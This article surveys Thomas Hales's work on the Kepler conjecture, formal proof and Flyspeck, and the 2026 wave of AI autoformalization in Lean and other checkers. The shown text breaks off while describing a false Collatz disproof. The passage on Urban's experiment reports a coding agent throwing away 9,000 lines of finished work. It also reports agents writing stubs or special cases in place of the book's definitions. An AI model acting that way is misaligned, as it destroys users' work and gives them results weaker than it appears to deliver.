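# Thomas Hales on AI, automated reasoning and the future of mathematical work

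## Thomas Hales, the Kepler conjecture and formal proof

Thomas Hales is a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to pack equal balls. He then led an eleven-year project in which computers checked a reworked version of the proof down to the axioms of mathematics. Since 2008 he has argued in essays and lectures that mathematicians should use computers to state and check their results. For most of that time very few did, because the work took years of skilled labour. In 2026 AI systems took over much of that labour, and in October Hales wrote a long guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog about how far people can rely on the results.

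Hales earned his doctorate in representation theory at Princeton under Robert Langlands, according to the Helix Center's biography, *Thomas Callister Hales*. He worked on Kepler's problem as a hobby in the evenings, "after doing my real research, so to speak", as he put it in Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question*. In 1994 he made the problem his main work and turned to computers, though he had hoped to find a conventional proof.

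### The conjecture and the proof of 1998

In his booklet on why snowflakes have six sides, Kepler described the arrangement that grocers use for oranges, now known as the face-centred cubic packing, and asserted that no other arrangement gets more balls into the same container. The density of a packing is the share of space that the balls fill. The face-centred cubic packing divides into cubes with a ball centred at each corner and at the middle of each face. Each cube contains an eighth of each of the eight corner balls and half of each of the six face balls, which makes four balls in all. If the balls have radius 1, the diagonal of a face is 4, so the edge is 2√2 and the volume of the cube is 16√2. Four balls of volume 4π/3 fill π/√18 of that, about 0.74. The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal balls, however irregular, has a higher density.

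The difficulty lies in irregular packings, since Gauss already knew that the face-centred cubic packing is the densest among lattices, the packings that repeat in a regular grid. For discs in the plane, irregular packings can be handled by giving each disc its own cell, the region closer to its centre than to any other, and showing that no cell can be smaller than those in the best lattice packing. This argument fails for balls in space because a ball can sit in a cell shaped like a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the cells in the face-centred cubic packing. A proof has to show that such small cells are always offset by extra space nearby.

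Hales's argument supposes that some packing has a density greater than 0.74 and looks for a contradiction. He divides space in a way that reduces the question to one ball and its near neighbours. The pattern of neighbours gives a planar graph, a network of points and lines drawn without crossings, and a packing denser than Kepler's would have to produce a graph that satisfies a long list of conditions. Hales called such graphs "tame". One computer program lists them all. A second checks whether each graph could come from an actual arrangement of balls. It loosens the geometric constraints into linear ones and shows that nothing satisfies even those. A third proves the many inequalities on which the argument depends, using interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a guaranteed lower and upper bound for each number instead of a rounded value. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*,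 a critical look back at the project, Hales (2024) recalls that learning about this technique in 1993 helped him decide to commit fully to the problem.

Hales worked on the proof with his graduate student Samuel Ferguson. The computations took about 2,000 hours on the workstations of the day, according to Hales's *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013). On 9 August 1998 Hales emailed colleagues that he had a solution, "to the best of my knowledge correct and complete". He later showed the email on a slide in his talk *Formal Abstracts* (2018).

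### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to check 300 pages of text and some 40,000 lines of custom computer code. In the 2018 slides, Hales says that the referees gave up in the fourth year, that the text got only spot checks, and that nobody ever checked the code.

That account comes from an author with a grievance, and other testimony is kinder to the referees. According to the editor's letter, which Hales quotes in his own essay *Formal Proof* (2008), the referees ran a seminar on the proof for a long time. They tested many local statements, some of which took weeks to confirm, and found each one correct. But they had "not been able to certify the correctness of the proof", and never would, because they had run out of energy. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias wrote in his description of the review that the referees came away strongly convinced that the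 approach was essentially correct. The editor and Hales agree that the referees could not certify the proof, though no one had found it wrong. It appeared in full only in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it.

In January 2003, Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof, "in an effort to bypass the referees", as he admits in the retrospective.

### What a formal proof is

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs to convince each other, and they skip routine steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a formal proof, every step has been checked, normally by computer, against the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic.

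Hales's own smallest example, from the 2008 essay, is 1 + 1 = 2. Start with 0 and an operation S, "the next number after". Define 1 as S(0) and 2 as S(1). Define addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Hales then writes the proof on one line, as 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2. A checker needs rather more:

| Step | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 = S(0) | definition of 1 |
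| 2 | 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) | step 1; the same operation on equals gives equals |
| 3 | 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) | second rule of addition, with a = 1 and b = 0 |
| 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | first rule of addition, with a = 1 |
| 5 | S(1 + 0) = S(1) | step 4; the same operation on equals gives equals |
| 6 | S(1) = 2 | definition of 2 |
| 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 | steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, chained together |

A machine can do all of this because none of it needs insight. For the same reason, people long thought the idea hopeless for real mathematics. The French group of mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki called a full formalization "absolutely unrealizable". By one calculation that Hales cites, the number 1 written out in full in their system takes over four trillion symbols.

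A proof assistant solves this problem. It is software in which people write formal proofs and the computer checks them. The user gives the larger steps and the software generates the small ones. Hales chose HOL Light, which is largely the work of John Harrison. Its logic has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms: an infinite collection exists, two functions that agree on every input are equal, and one can always choose an element from a nonempty collection.

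Such software can contain a great deal of code, and anybody may add more, but users have to trust only the machine it runs on and the kernel, the small part of the program that does the final checking. Hales (2014) explains the design in *Developments in Formal Proofs*. The program treats "theorem" as a special type of data, and the programming language allows only the kernel to create data of that type. All other code has to submit its steps to the kernel, and if a step breaks the rules, no theorem is created. In HOL Light the kernel is about 400 lines long, short enough for a person to read.

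### Flyspeck

The project's name, Flyspeck, came from the initials FPK, for Formal Proof of Kepler; "to flyspeck" can also mean to scrutinize. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) is the project's official account and lists 22 authors. The main groups worked in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi.

They first had to pin down the statement. A packing becomes a set V of points in space, the centres of balls of radius 1, with no two points closer than 2. The theorem is that for every such V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r around the origin contains at most

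πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one unit ball, so dividing by r³ turns the count into a density, apart from balls that stick out at the edge. The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r, and the second term vanishes as the container grows. The team chose this form because it avoids any mention of volumes or limits, which would have needed definitions of their own.

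Hales reworked the old proof instead of simply transcribing it. Written in the detail that formalization requires, the text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, and Hales rebuilt the argument around it. He says that almost until the end, whenever he had to choose between improving the mathematics and formalizing what he had, improving it was the better use of his time.

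In 2008 Hales forecast that the formal proof might take as many as twenty work-years. It took about twenty and came to about 500,000 lines of proof scripts. The main part runs on a laptop in five hours. Ordinary floating-point code checks the nearly one thousand inequalities in about ten hours, but checking them formally takes about 5,000 processor hours, even after heavy optimization by Alexey Solovyev, because every arithmetical operation has to go through the kernel as a logical inference. The team finished in 2014, and the journal version came out in 2017. This time a referee could and did rerun the whole check.

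While formalising the proof, the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in what Hales calls the main estimate, the hardest part of the original text, and had survived into the published proof. All the errors were repairable, and the theorem stood. This can be read in favour of the referees, whose overall judgement was right, but it is better evidence for Hales's case for formal proof, because a dozen experts had spot-checked the proof for years and still missed a real mistake in its most delicate part.

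The project's own members qualify the result in two ways. Because they formalized the rebuilt proof, Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 proof or its code is free of error. The formal proof also spans more than one proof assistant. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow verified the list of tame graphs in Isabelle, and the resulting statement was then translated by hand into HOL Light, where it is an assumption. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) described a single proof in a single assistant as the "ultimate aim". More than a decade later, Hales still called the hand translation the weakest link in the project.

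### Lean and mathlib

Most mathematicians who take up formal proof today use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, rather than either of those systems. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and de Moura (2026) stresses in *Lean* that it too has a small kernel. Its logic is a form of type theory, in which every expression has a type (number, function, set of points) and the software rejects expressions that mix types wrongly. In an example Hales borrows from the Dutch pioneer N. G. de Bruijn, ordinary set theory lets one ask whether the union of the cosine function and the number e contains a finite geometry, but in type theory the question is a syntax error.

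*Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* illustrates the work with a short Lean proof that twice the sum of the numbers up to n equals n(n + 1). The user tells Lean to argue by induction. For n = 0 both sides are 0, and a command for automatic simplification proves this case. For the step from n to n + 1, the user unfolds the definition of the sum, which gives 2(n + 1) plus twice the old sum. The user then replaces twice the old sum with n(n + 1), by the induction hypothesis, and rearranges. Each rearrangement is a command that names a law of arithmetic already in the library, such as the distributive law. The user never works at the level of the table above.

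The results a user can cite therefore matter a great deal. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib, the shared library of mathematics formalized in Lean. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. Flyspeck's members, by contrast, proved most lemmas in the narrowest form that would serve, and Hales has since written that the material needs further work before others can use it.

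Hales was slow to embrace Lean fully. He attended a Lean seminar as early as 2015, and he praised the system's clean syntax and well-understood logic. But in *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking*, Hales (2019) also listed a steep learning curve, poor performance and a bloated kernel among its faults, and called the system "experimental, evolving, and unstable". Each new version had broken the previous version's libraries. He was describing Lean 3, as Lean 4 had not yet been released.

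### Talks and writings, 2008 to 2026

Hales has presented his views piecemeal, often on slides, and some of his forecasts and technical judgments quickly became outdated. He has been interested in AI since at least 2019, when he co-chaired the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving (AITP), a role he held again in 2023.

- December 2008: *Formal Proof*, an essay in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, introduces proof assistants to mathematicians and asks how far to trust them.
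- 2013: *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* surveys what computers had done for mathematics, in calculation and in proof.
- August 2014: *Developments in Formal Proofs* covers the reliability of HOL Light, the formal proof of a landmark theorem on finite groups, and automation.
- January 2016: Hales speaks at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Seattle, a talk that prompted Scientific American's *Thinking about How and Why We Prove*.
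- 10 July 2017: *Big Conjectures*, a lecture at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, is about whether formalization can help people understand the statements of hard conjectures.
- July 2018: *Formal Abstracts*, a talk from the week before that year's Fields Medals, proposes a machine-readable statement of the main results of every published paper, without the proofs.
- 18 September 2018: Hales reviews Lean on his own blog. Kevin Buzzard, who guided students in Lean at Imperial College London, asked the system's other users the same day, in the chat thread *Hales' review of Lean* (2018), to respond to the criticisms.
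- 27 May 2019: *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking* deals with the vocabulary of mathematics and with restricted forms of English that a computer can parse.
- 5 October 2019: Hales joins a roundtable at the Helix Center, "Mechanization of Math".
- September 2022, posted in February 2024: the retrospective on Flyspeck sets out what he would do differently.
- Summer 2026: at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Hales explains in conversation why he is not endorsing the Leiden Declaration, a statement that would reserve authorship for humans. This is second-hand, from Michael Harris in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*.
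- 9 October 2026: the guest post on Tao's blog takes up the reliability of Lean and the arrival of autoformalization, the formalization of mathematics by AI.

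## How machines come to state, find and write proofs

To produce a formal proof, somebody has to state the theorem in the language of a proof assistant, find an argument for it, and write the argument out in enough detail for the kernel to accept it. In Flyspeck, people did most of the work in all three steps. Hales long expected machines to take over parts of this work, but it happened in a different order than he expected. In 2016 he thought that mathematicians could begin to state all their new theorems formally, but that formal proofs of all of them would have to wait. By 2026 AI systems were writing formal proofs millions of lines long, while people still had to check by hand that the statements were right.

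### Statements without proofs

On a slide dated 6 January 2016, which he went on showing for years, Hales proposed a service that would publish "formal abstracts" of mathematical papers. It had three requirements:

- The service gives the main theorems of every published paper in a language that both people and machines can read.
- It links each term in those theorems to a precise definition, also readable by both.
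- It grounds every statement and definition in some foundational system for mathematics, such as set theory or type theory.

The Formal Abstracts project began in 2017. Its web page defines a formal abstract as covering the main results of a paper, including definitions and conjectures, but not the proofs. A formal abstract is therefore different from a translation of the paper's own abstract. Flyspeck had supported Hales's premise that, with the technology of the day, it was "not reasonable to ask for all proofs to be formalized".

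Hales wanted to bring the benefits of proof assistants to mathematicians. He also wanted mathematics to set a standard for the sciences, because he thinks many software bugs are slips in logic. His examples include the Pentium chip's division error and the Heartbleed security hole. He wanted material for machine learning too, because a program that searches the literature, suggests conjectures or looks for counterexamples needs statements it can process. Mathematics suits a database of such statements unusually well, he argued, because a computer can represent a theorem exactly but can only approximate a chemical compound.

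When Hales described his proposed database of statements at the Newton Institute in July 2017, somebody in the audience asked which proof assistant he would use, and he said Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who had never heard of Lean, looked it up, found that it contained hardly any mathematics, and decided to experiment with it, as he recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*. He later led the main human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

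Even stating a theorem can be hard. In slides from 2018, Hales tried to state the work of the favourites in an online poll for that year's Fields Medals. Maryna Viazovska's theorem takes one sentence: no packing of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than the E8 packing. Peter Scholze's work needs perfectoid fields, whose definition uses complete non-archimedean fields, value groups and the Frobenius map, each of which needs its own definition. For Alessio Figalli, Hales wrote only two question marks and "improved versions of this and that in optimal transport". The slides also show a poster by Kenny Lau, who had set out to state one theorem of number theory, a simple case of the local Langlands correspondence, in Lean. His files, with all the definitions that the statement needs, ran to 3,102 lines.

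### "What is a group?"

Hales used the word "group" to show why definitions are hard to capture. In the textbook definition, a group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and −5 as the inverse of 5.

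Many mathematicians need groups with more structure than this. A Lie group is also a smooth shape, and its operations must be smooth. A topological group is also a topological space, and its operations must be continuous. One definition can cover all these cases by requiring the group's operations to be maps in a chosen category, which is a collection of objects together with the maps that preserve their structure. The category of sets gives ordinary groups, and the category of smooth manifolds gives Lie groups.

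The general definition, which therefore looks like the right one for a library, does not cover Poisson–Lie groups. Their inverse operation in general reverses part of the structure instead of preserving it. Quantum groups belong to the category of Hopf algebras with all the arrows reversed, and in general have no set of elements to multiply. Hales also lists compact matrix quantum groups, 2-groups, n-groups and formal groups, some of them with no definition filled in.

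Readers can tell from context which kind of group an author means, but a library needs a definition of each kind and a record of how they are related. Even for ordinary groups, its designers have to decide whether a group is the set alone or the set bundled with its operation, identity and inverse. Hales notes that a topological group is, strictly speaking, neither a group nor a topological space, though mathematicians treat it as both. At the time, Lean had separate libraries for groups written with a multiplication sign and groups written with a plus sign, which he thought mathematicians would find absurd.

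Leaving out the proofs makes the problem worse. Floris van Doorn, who was about to join the project, listed the difficulties in a talk in August 2018. It is extremely hard to get a definition right until somebody proves theorems about it. One definition in Flyspeck took nearly 40 revisions. Some definitions also depend on a proof, because they name an object that a theorem shows to exist. Van Doorn's solution was "Do Formal Abstracts anyway", with a small team building the first library and a support team in Hanoi polishing what outsiders sent in. He also called the project "vaporware" as it then stood. Its web page describes a design phase in which the team is not seeking contributions.

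### A restricted English

A mathematician publishing a formal abstract has to write it in a language that few mathematicians know. Hales hoped to avoid this by having the computer read something close to English. In his 2013 essay, he praised a thesis by Mohan Ganesalingam on the language of mathematics, which deals at length with ambiguity. In "P is prime", for instance, P could be a number, an ideal or a manifold. Ganesalingam resolves this by attaching a type to every term, so if the text has introduced P as a number, only one reading is left. Hales concluded that machine translation of mathematical prose into faithful formal syntax was "a realistic hope" for the near future.

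By 2019 Hales was proposing a controlled natural language for Lean, a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar and fixed meanings that English speakers can largely follow without training. His model was Naproche-SAD, a system of about 8,000 lines of code that turns restricted English into first-order logic. Most of its grammar is fixed, but authors can extend it by defining new terms, which the parser then accepts in later sentences. Hales was struck by how little linguistics this takes, since stock phrases, synonyms and filler words are enough to produce passable English.

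His experience with Flyspeck gave him a practical reason. The project had a book for people and a set of scripts for the computer, and the team had to keep the two consistent. They gave each lemma a random seven-letter code that appeared in both. For example, OUIJTWY labels the fact that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees. In his retrospective, Hales says that keeping the texts aligned took considerable effort, and that in a second-generation proof he would insist on generating the formal text automatically from the readable one.

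Language models have since removed much of the need for this because they can read ordinary papers. A controlled language still has the advantage that its parser follows fixed rules, so a given sentence in a given context always produces the same formal statement, and an author can learn what that will be. A language model has to infer the author's meaning and may get it wrong.

### Searching for proofs

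Automated proof search goes back to the early days of computing. Its classic method is resolution, which looks for a contradiction. The program adds the negation of the desired theorem to the axioms and combines statements in pairs, concluding "A or B" from "P or A" and "not P or B". Hales's example is the theorem that every infinite set has a member. Suppose c is an infinite set with no members, and therefore empty. One of the axioms is that if one empty set is infinite, all of them are, so the standard empty set is infinite. But it is finite by another axiom, and no set is both. The program reaches this contradiction in six steps.

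In the early 1970s such programs usually ran out of memory on nontrivial problems. By the time of Hales's essay they had become useful inside proof assistants, and his main example was Sledgehammer, Lawrence Paulson's tool for Isabelle. The user states a goal. Sledgehammer picks a few hundred theorems from the library that look relevant, strips out type information to speed up the search, and sends the problem to several provers at once. If one succeeds, Isabelle builds a proper formal proof from the theorems the prover used. This step is essential because stripping the types can make the library contradictory. Josef Urban's program MaLARea once "proved" an entire set of test problems by finding such a contradiction and using it every time.

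Three provers with two minutes each produced complete formal proofs for 48% of 1,240 goals from a variety of Isabelle projects. Hales called the results astounding and thought the same proofs might represent years of human labour. But he wrote that people still had to think "very long and hard" about how to build a computer that could imitate a living mathematician.

Sledgehammer chose its theorems by rules of thumb. In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) had a program learn from earlier proofs which theorems to choose, and tested it on Hales's own project. The system went through 14,185 theorems from Flyspeck and its underlying library in order, starting from the axioms, and at each one could use only the theorems and proofs that came before. The learning program compared the new statement with earlier ones and selected the theorems most likely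 to help, and automated provers then tried to prove it. With 30 seconds per theorem on a workstation with 14 processors, the system proved 39% of the theorems.

When Kaliszyk and Urban instead gave the provers the same theorems that the human proof had used, seven methods running together proved 50% of the test theorems. The percentages also make the system look stronger than it was, because a formal library contains many small facts. One of the test theorems, for example, is that two real numbers are equal exactly when their inverses are. But a few of the machine's proofs used quite different ideas from the human ones, and some were simpler.

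The work addressed a real problem in writing formal proofs. Hales says much of the time goes into finding the name of the theorem one needs, and he recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. But he did not foresee how far machine learning would go. In the 2022 retrospective, he suggests only that it "might be tried" on the inequalities in the Kepler proof. Many sets of inequalities would imply the theorem, and a program might learn to find one that takes less time to verify.

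Four years later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Finding a proof and formalizing it have also begun to merge. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, its AI model Claude often writes Lean while still working on a new result, and appears to use the partial proofs to test its ideas.

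### Translating known proofs

In 2013 Hales called constructing a formal proof from a mathematical text "extremely arduous", and he thought the field's most pressing concern was to reduce the skilled labour required. He cited a forecast of about fifty years for Fermat's Last Theorem alone. Urban recalls in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) that in 2014 he estimated autoformalization would take 25 years. In 2022 Buzzard told Quanta Magazine that proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean would take hundreds of person-years.

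In his guest post of October 2026, Hales declares autoformalization "a practical reality" and lists the milestones:

- September 2025: the company Math Inc. formalizes the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. Hales calls this only "quasi" autoformalization, because people had to give guidance whenever the AI got stuck.
- January 2026: Urban reports 130,000 lines of topology in two weeks.
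- March 2026: Math Inc. formalizes the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, a relative of the Kepler conjecture. The proof has about 500,000 lines, later cut to about 200,000.
- May 2026: a group at Meta formalizes a large part of 26 mathematical textbooks, in a project called ATLAS.
- September 2026: Anthropic announces a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines written in 11 days. Four days later OpenAI announces a new theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a Lean formalization already attached.

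Urban's experiment shows how simple the method can be. He gave a commercial coding agent a topology textbook by James Munkres, a file of rules, and Megalodon, a little-known proof checker. The agent wrote definitions and proofs, ran the checker, read the errors and tried again. It could mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder and return to it later. Whenever it stopped for 60 seconds, a script sent it the same instruction to carry on, which happened perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. Subscription fees came to about $100. Urban intervened mostly to set priorities. For example, he told the agent to finish proving the Tietze extension theorem, which took another 20 hours and produced a proof of more than 10,000 lines. He also had to add a rule against discarding finished work after the agent threw away 9,000 lines.

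The method also works at larger scale and in ordinary research. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report using 30,000 agents at Meta to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week. They estimate that this cost no more than the salaries of a human team. The mathematician Scott Armstrong had not expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of 2026, but he reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) that formalizing one of them, 145 pages long, took about 36 hours.

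For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line goal statement and occasionally advised on priorities. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, which let dozens of them work in parallel. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said that the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about formalization, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

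### Fermat and Flyspeck

Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, compares Claude's 11 days with Flyspeck's 11 years. Claude was much faster, but the two projects involved different work. Hales divides formalizers into "scribes", who copy an existing proof faithfully, and "revisionists", who overhaul it. He counts himself as a revisionist, whereas Claude followed a simplified exposition of a proof that experts had studied for three decades. Claude also built on mathlib and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

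Line counts are even harder to compare, because length is a poor measure of how much mathematics a proof contains. The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, 26 times Flyspeck's 500,000 and more than five times as many as all of mathlib. About 2.5 million of them are automatically generated boilerplate. Most of the rest is machine-written too, and Anthropic says it is not yet in a form that could be accepted into mathlib. Pruning removed more than half of Math Inc.'s proof in 24 dimensions, and the shorter version still proved the same theorem.

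Dividing the number of lines by the number of pages in the original text shows how widely the figures vary:

| Text | Proof assistant | Pages | Lines | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | Lean | over 500 | 130,000 | under 260 |
| Munkres's topology, all 39 sections | Isabelle | 241 | 85,472 | about 355 |
| Munkres's topology, a large part (Urban) | Megalodon | 241 | 160,000 | over 660 |
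| Research paper (Armstrong) | Lean | 145 | 270,000 | about 1,860 |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | 129 | 13 million | about 100,000 |

The two versions of Munkres are the easiest to compare because they formalize the same book. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers all of it in little more than half the lines Urban needed for part of it. One likely reason is that its agents made heavy use of Sledgehammer, which can replace many detailed steps with a single command. The figure for Fermat is high mainly because Wiles's 129 pages cite a vast literature, much of which Claude also had to formalize. A proof may also be short because the library already contained the hard parts.

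A better measure would be how much of the work other people can use. Jared Lichtman, who launched a project in September 2026 to turn all known mathematics into formal code, invites people to imagine the next trillion lines. Avigad and colleagues favour large-scale formalization but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They write that doing it poorly would waste resources at best and would more probably do lasting damage.

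The textbook projects also face the difficulty that formal abstracts ran into. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, consider translating a whole text faithfully much harder than proving a fixed formal statement. Fermat's theorem was the easier kind of task, since mathlib already contained the statement and the agents only had to prove it. With a textbook, the AI also has to write the definitions and statements. Urban found that his agents sometimes wrote a stub or a special case where the book had a general definition, and he warns that an agent may later forget this and build on the faulty version. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes the formalization of a probability textbook in which an AI agent translated the definitions, theorems and proofs, and the researchers then checked the meaning of the statements by hand.

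## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Hales writes in his guest post that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A formal proof offers that reliability only if its logic is consistent, the kernel that checked it works correctly, and the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In 2026 the logic caused no problems, but Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, and mathematicians found that several large AI-written projects had wrong, missing or unchecked statements.

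### Why Hales wants proofs checked

Hales's reasons are scattered over essays from 2008 and 2013 and slides dated January 2016. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Science and engineering rely on mathematics.
2. Mathematicians make mistakes that referees miss.
3. Many software failures are slips in logical or mathematical reasoning.
4. Mathematics influences the standards of other fields.

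Hales concludes that mathematicians should use the move from paper to computer to raise their standards. He warns on the slides that "the entire world will be worse off" if they promote sloppy systems instead.

Science relies on mathematics, and in 2013 Hales listed examples from encryption and medical imaging to climate models. He also listed mathematical mistakes. In 1848 Jakob Steiner counted 7,776 conics that touch five given conics, when there are only 3,264. An incorrect solution to one of Hilbert's problems was accepted from 1908 until 1989. But it is hard to see what harm these mistakes did outside mathematics. Hales says that incorrect proofs of *correct* statements are too common to catalogue, and an engineer who uses a true theorem is safe even if its published proof has a gap, as was the case with the Kepler conjecture.

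The argument is stronger for software. Besides the Pentium's division error, Hales cites in his slides the Ariane 5 rocket, whose explosion he says cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Proof assistants can help here directly, since engineers already use them to verify chips, compilers and operating systems. But a proof that the code met its old requirements would not have prevented the explosion, because Ariane 5's guidance software included code from Ariane 4 that failed on a value the older rocket could never have produced.

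Hales asserts the fourth premise more than he argues for it. Computer science has also influenced mathematics. By his account, computer scientists originally created the HOL family of proof assistants to verify hardware, and he later used one of them for Flyspeck.

### The logic

In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the idea that every condition defines a set. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. If a proof assistant's logic allowed this contradiction, its kernel would accept a proof of anything, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement.

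Mathematicians found two ways to avoid Russell's paradox. One was Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory, which allow a condition to pick out members only from a set that already exists. Given a set A, let R be the set of those members of A that are not members of themselves. If R were in A, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Russell's argument therefore proves only that R is not in A. Since A could be any set, no set contains everything.

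Russell's own solution was type theory, which he introduced in 1903. In type theory, "x is a member of X" makes sense only if X is a set of things of x's type. "X is not a member of X" breaks this rule whatever X is, so nobody can define Russell's set.

Lean's type theory is the calculus of inductive constructions, in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that the object has the type its author gave it.

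Hales reassures mathematicians brought up on set theory by citing Benjamin Werner's 1997 paper "Sets in Types, Types in Sets". Werner showed how to encode ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, in a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. He also encoded a version of that type theory in ZFC, with the added assumption that there are infinite sets of certain very large sizes, called inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in the type theory would then translate into a contradiction in this extended set theory.

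Werner's version of the calculus is not exactly Lean's, but Mario Carneiro later built on Werner's work to model Lean's own logic in set theory, again with inaccessible cardinals. Hales counted this among Lean's strengths in 2019. HOL Light requires a weaker assumption, as its logic is consistent if ZFC is. All of these guarantees are relative, and Gödel's theorem rules out anything much better, since a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. But a mathematician who already trusts set theory has to assume little more.

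### The kernel

A program that checks proofs must itself be checked. Hales conceded in 2008 that this creates a regress, but called it "a rather manageable regress". HOL Light's kernel had fewer than 500 lines, so it would contain about five bugs at the rate he gives for ordinary commercial software (one per hundred lines) and probably none at the rate for the most reliable software ever written (less than one per 10,000 lines). Users of the best proof assistants had found three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years. He knew of only one proof retracted because of such a bug, and it came from a system he did not rank among the best.

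As an extra safeguard, Hales wanted to translate proofs from one proof assistant into another and check them again. If n independent systems each accept a false proof with probability p, they all accept it with probability pⁿ. If each system accepts one false proof in a thousand, two systems would both accept only one in a million.

By 2013 Hales was also worrying about hardware. Cosmic rays produce particles that can flip a bit in a computer's memory. He estimated that a famous calculation in algebra, which took 77 hours and 64 gigabytes of memory, would have had about 40 such errors, though about five repetitions gave identical results. He now called himself a "computational formalist", someone who accepts that all methods of checking, by person or machine, have physical limits.

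The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has checked, but he considers this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not *know* they are true until he has studied them himself. The objection is fair, and it also applies to most of what mathematicians cite. In 2008 Hales gave the example of a 1,728-page paper by Frederick Almgren. Hales thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and to cite it sooner he would have to trust the reputations of the author and the editors. Mathematicians who rely on a proof assistant are at least trusting a program that anyone can inspect and run again.

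### Hales's criticisms of Lean

Hales made eleven complaints about Lean in a 2018 review, which he repeated on slides in 2019. Most were about convenience. For example, he thought Lean was bad at handling "diamonds", where a structure inherits from two others that share a common ancestor, and he disliked having to spell out information that mathematicians leave implicit.

Hales's complaint that Lean's kernel was "bloated" is the one that bears on trust, because each added feature means more code that has to be right. He had heard that the developers would soon move mutually inductive types into the kernel to improve performance. An inductive type is defined by a starting point and rules for building more objects, as the natural numbers are built from 0 and "the next number after". Mutually inductive types refer to each other in their definitions. In the thread that Buzzard started, Simon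 Hudon replied that the charge made no sense to him. He pointed out that Lean had removed several features from its kernel that Coq kept in its own, and that HOL Light's logic was too different for a meaningful comparison.

Hales was not consistent about this. In the same slides, he listed "a small trusted kernel" among Lean's attractions and said that independent versions of the kernel, one of them about 2,000 lines long, remove *any* concern about a bug in the official one.

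### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that "disproved" the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

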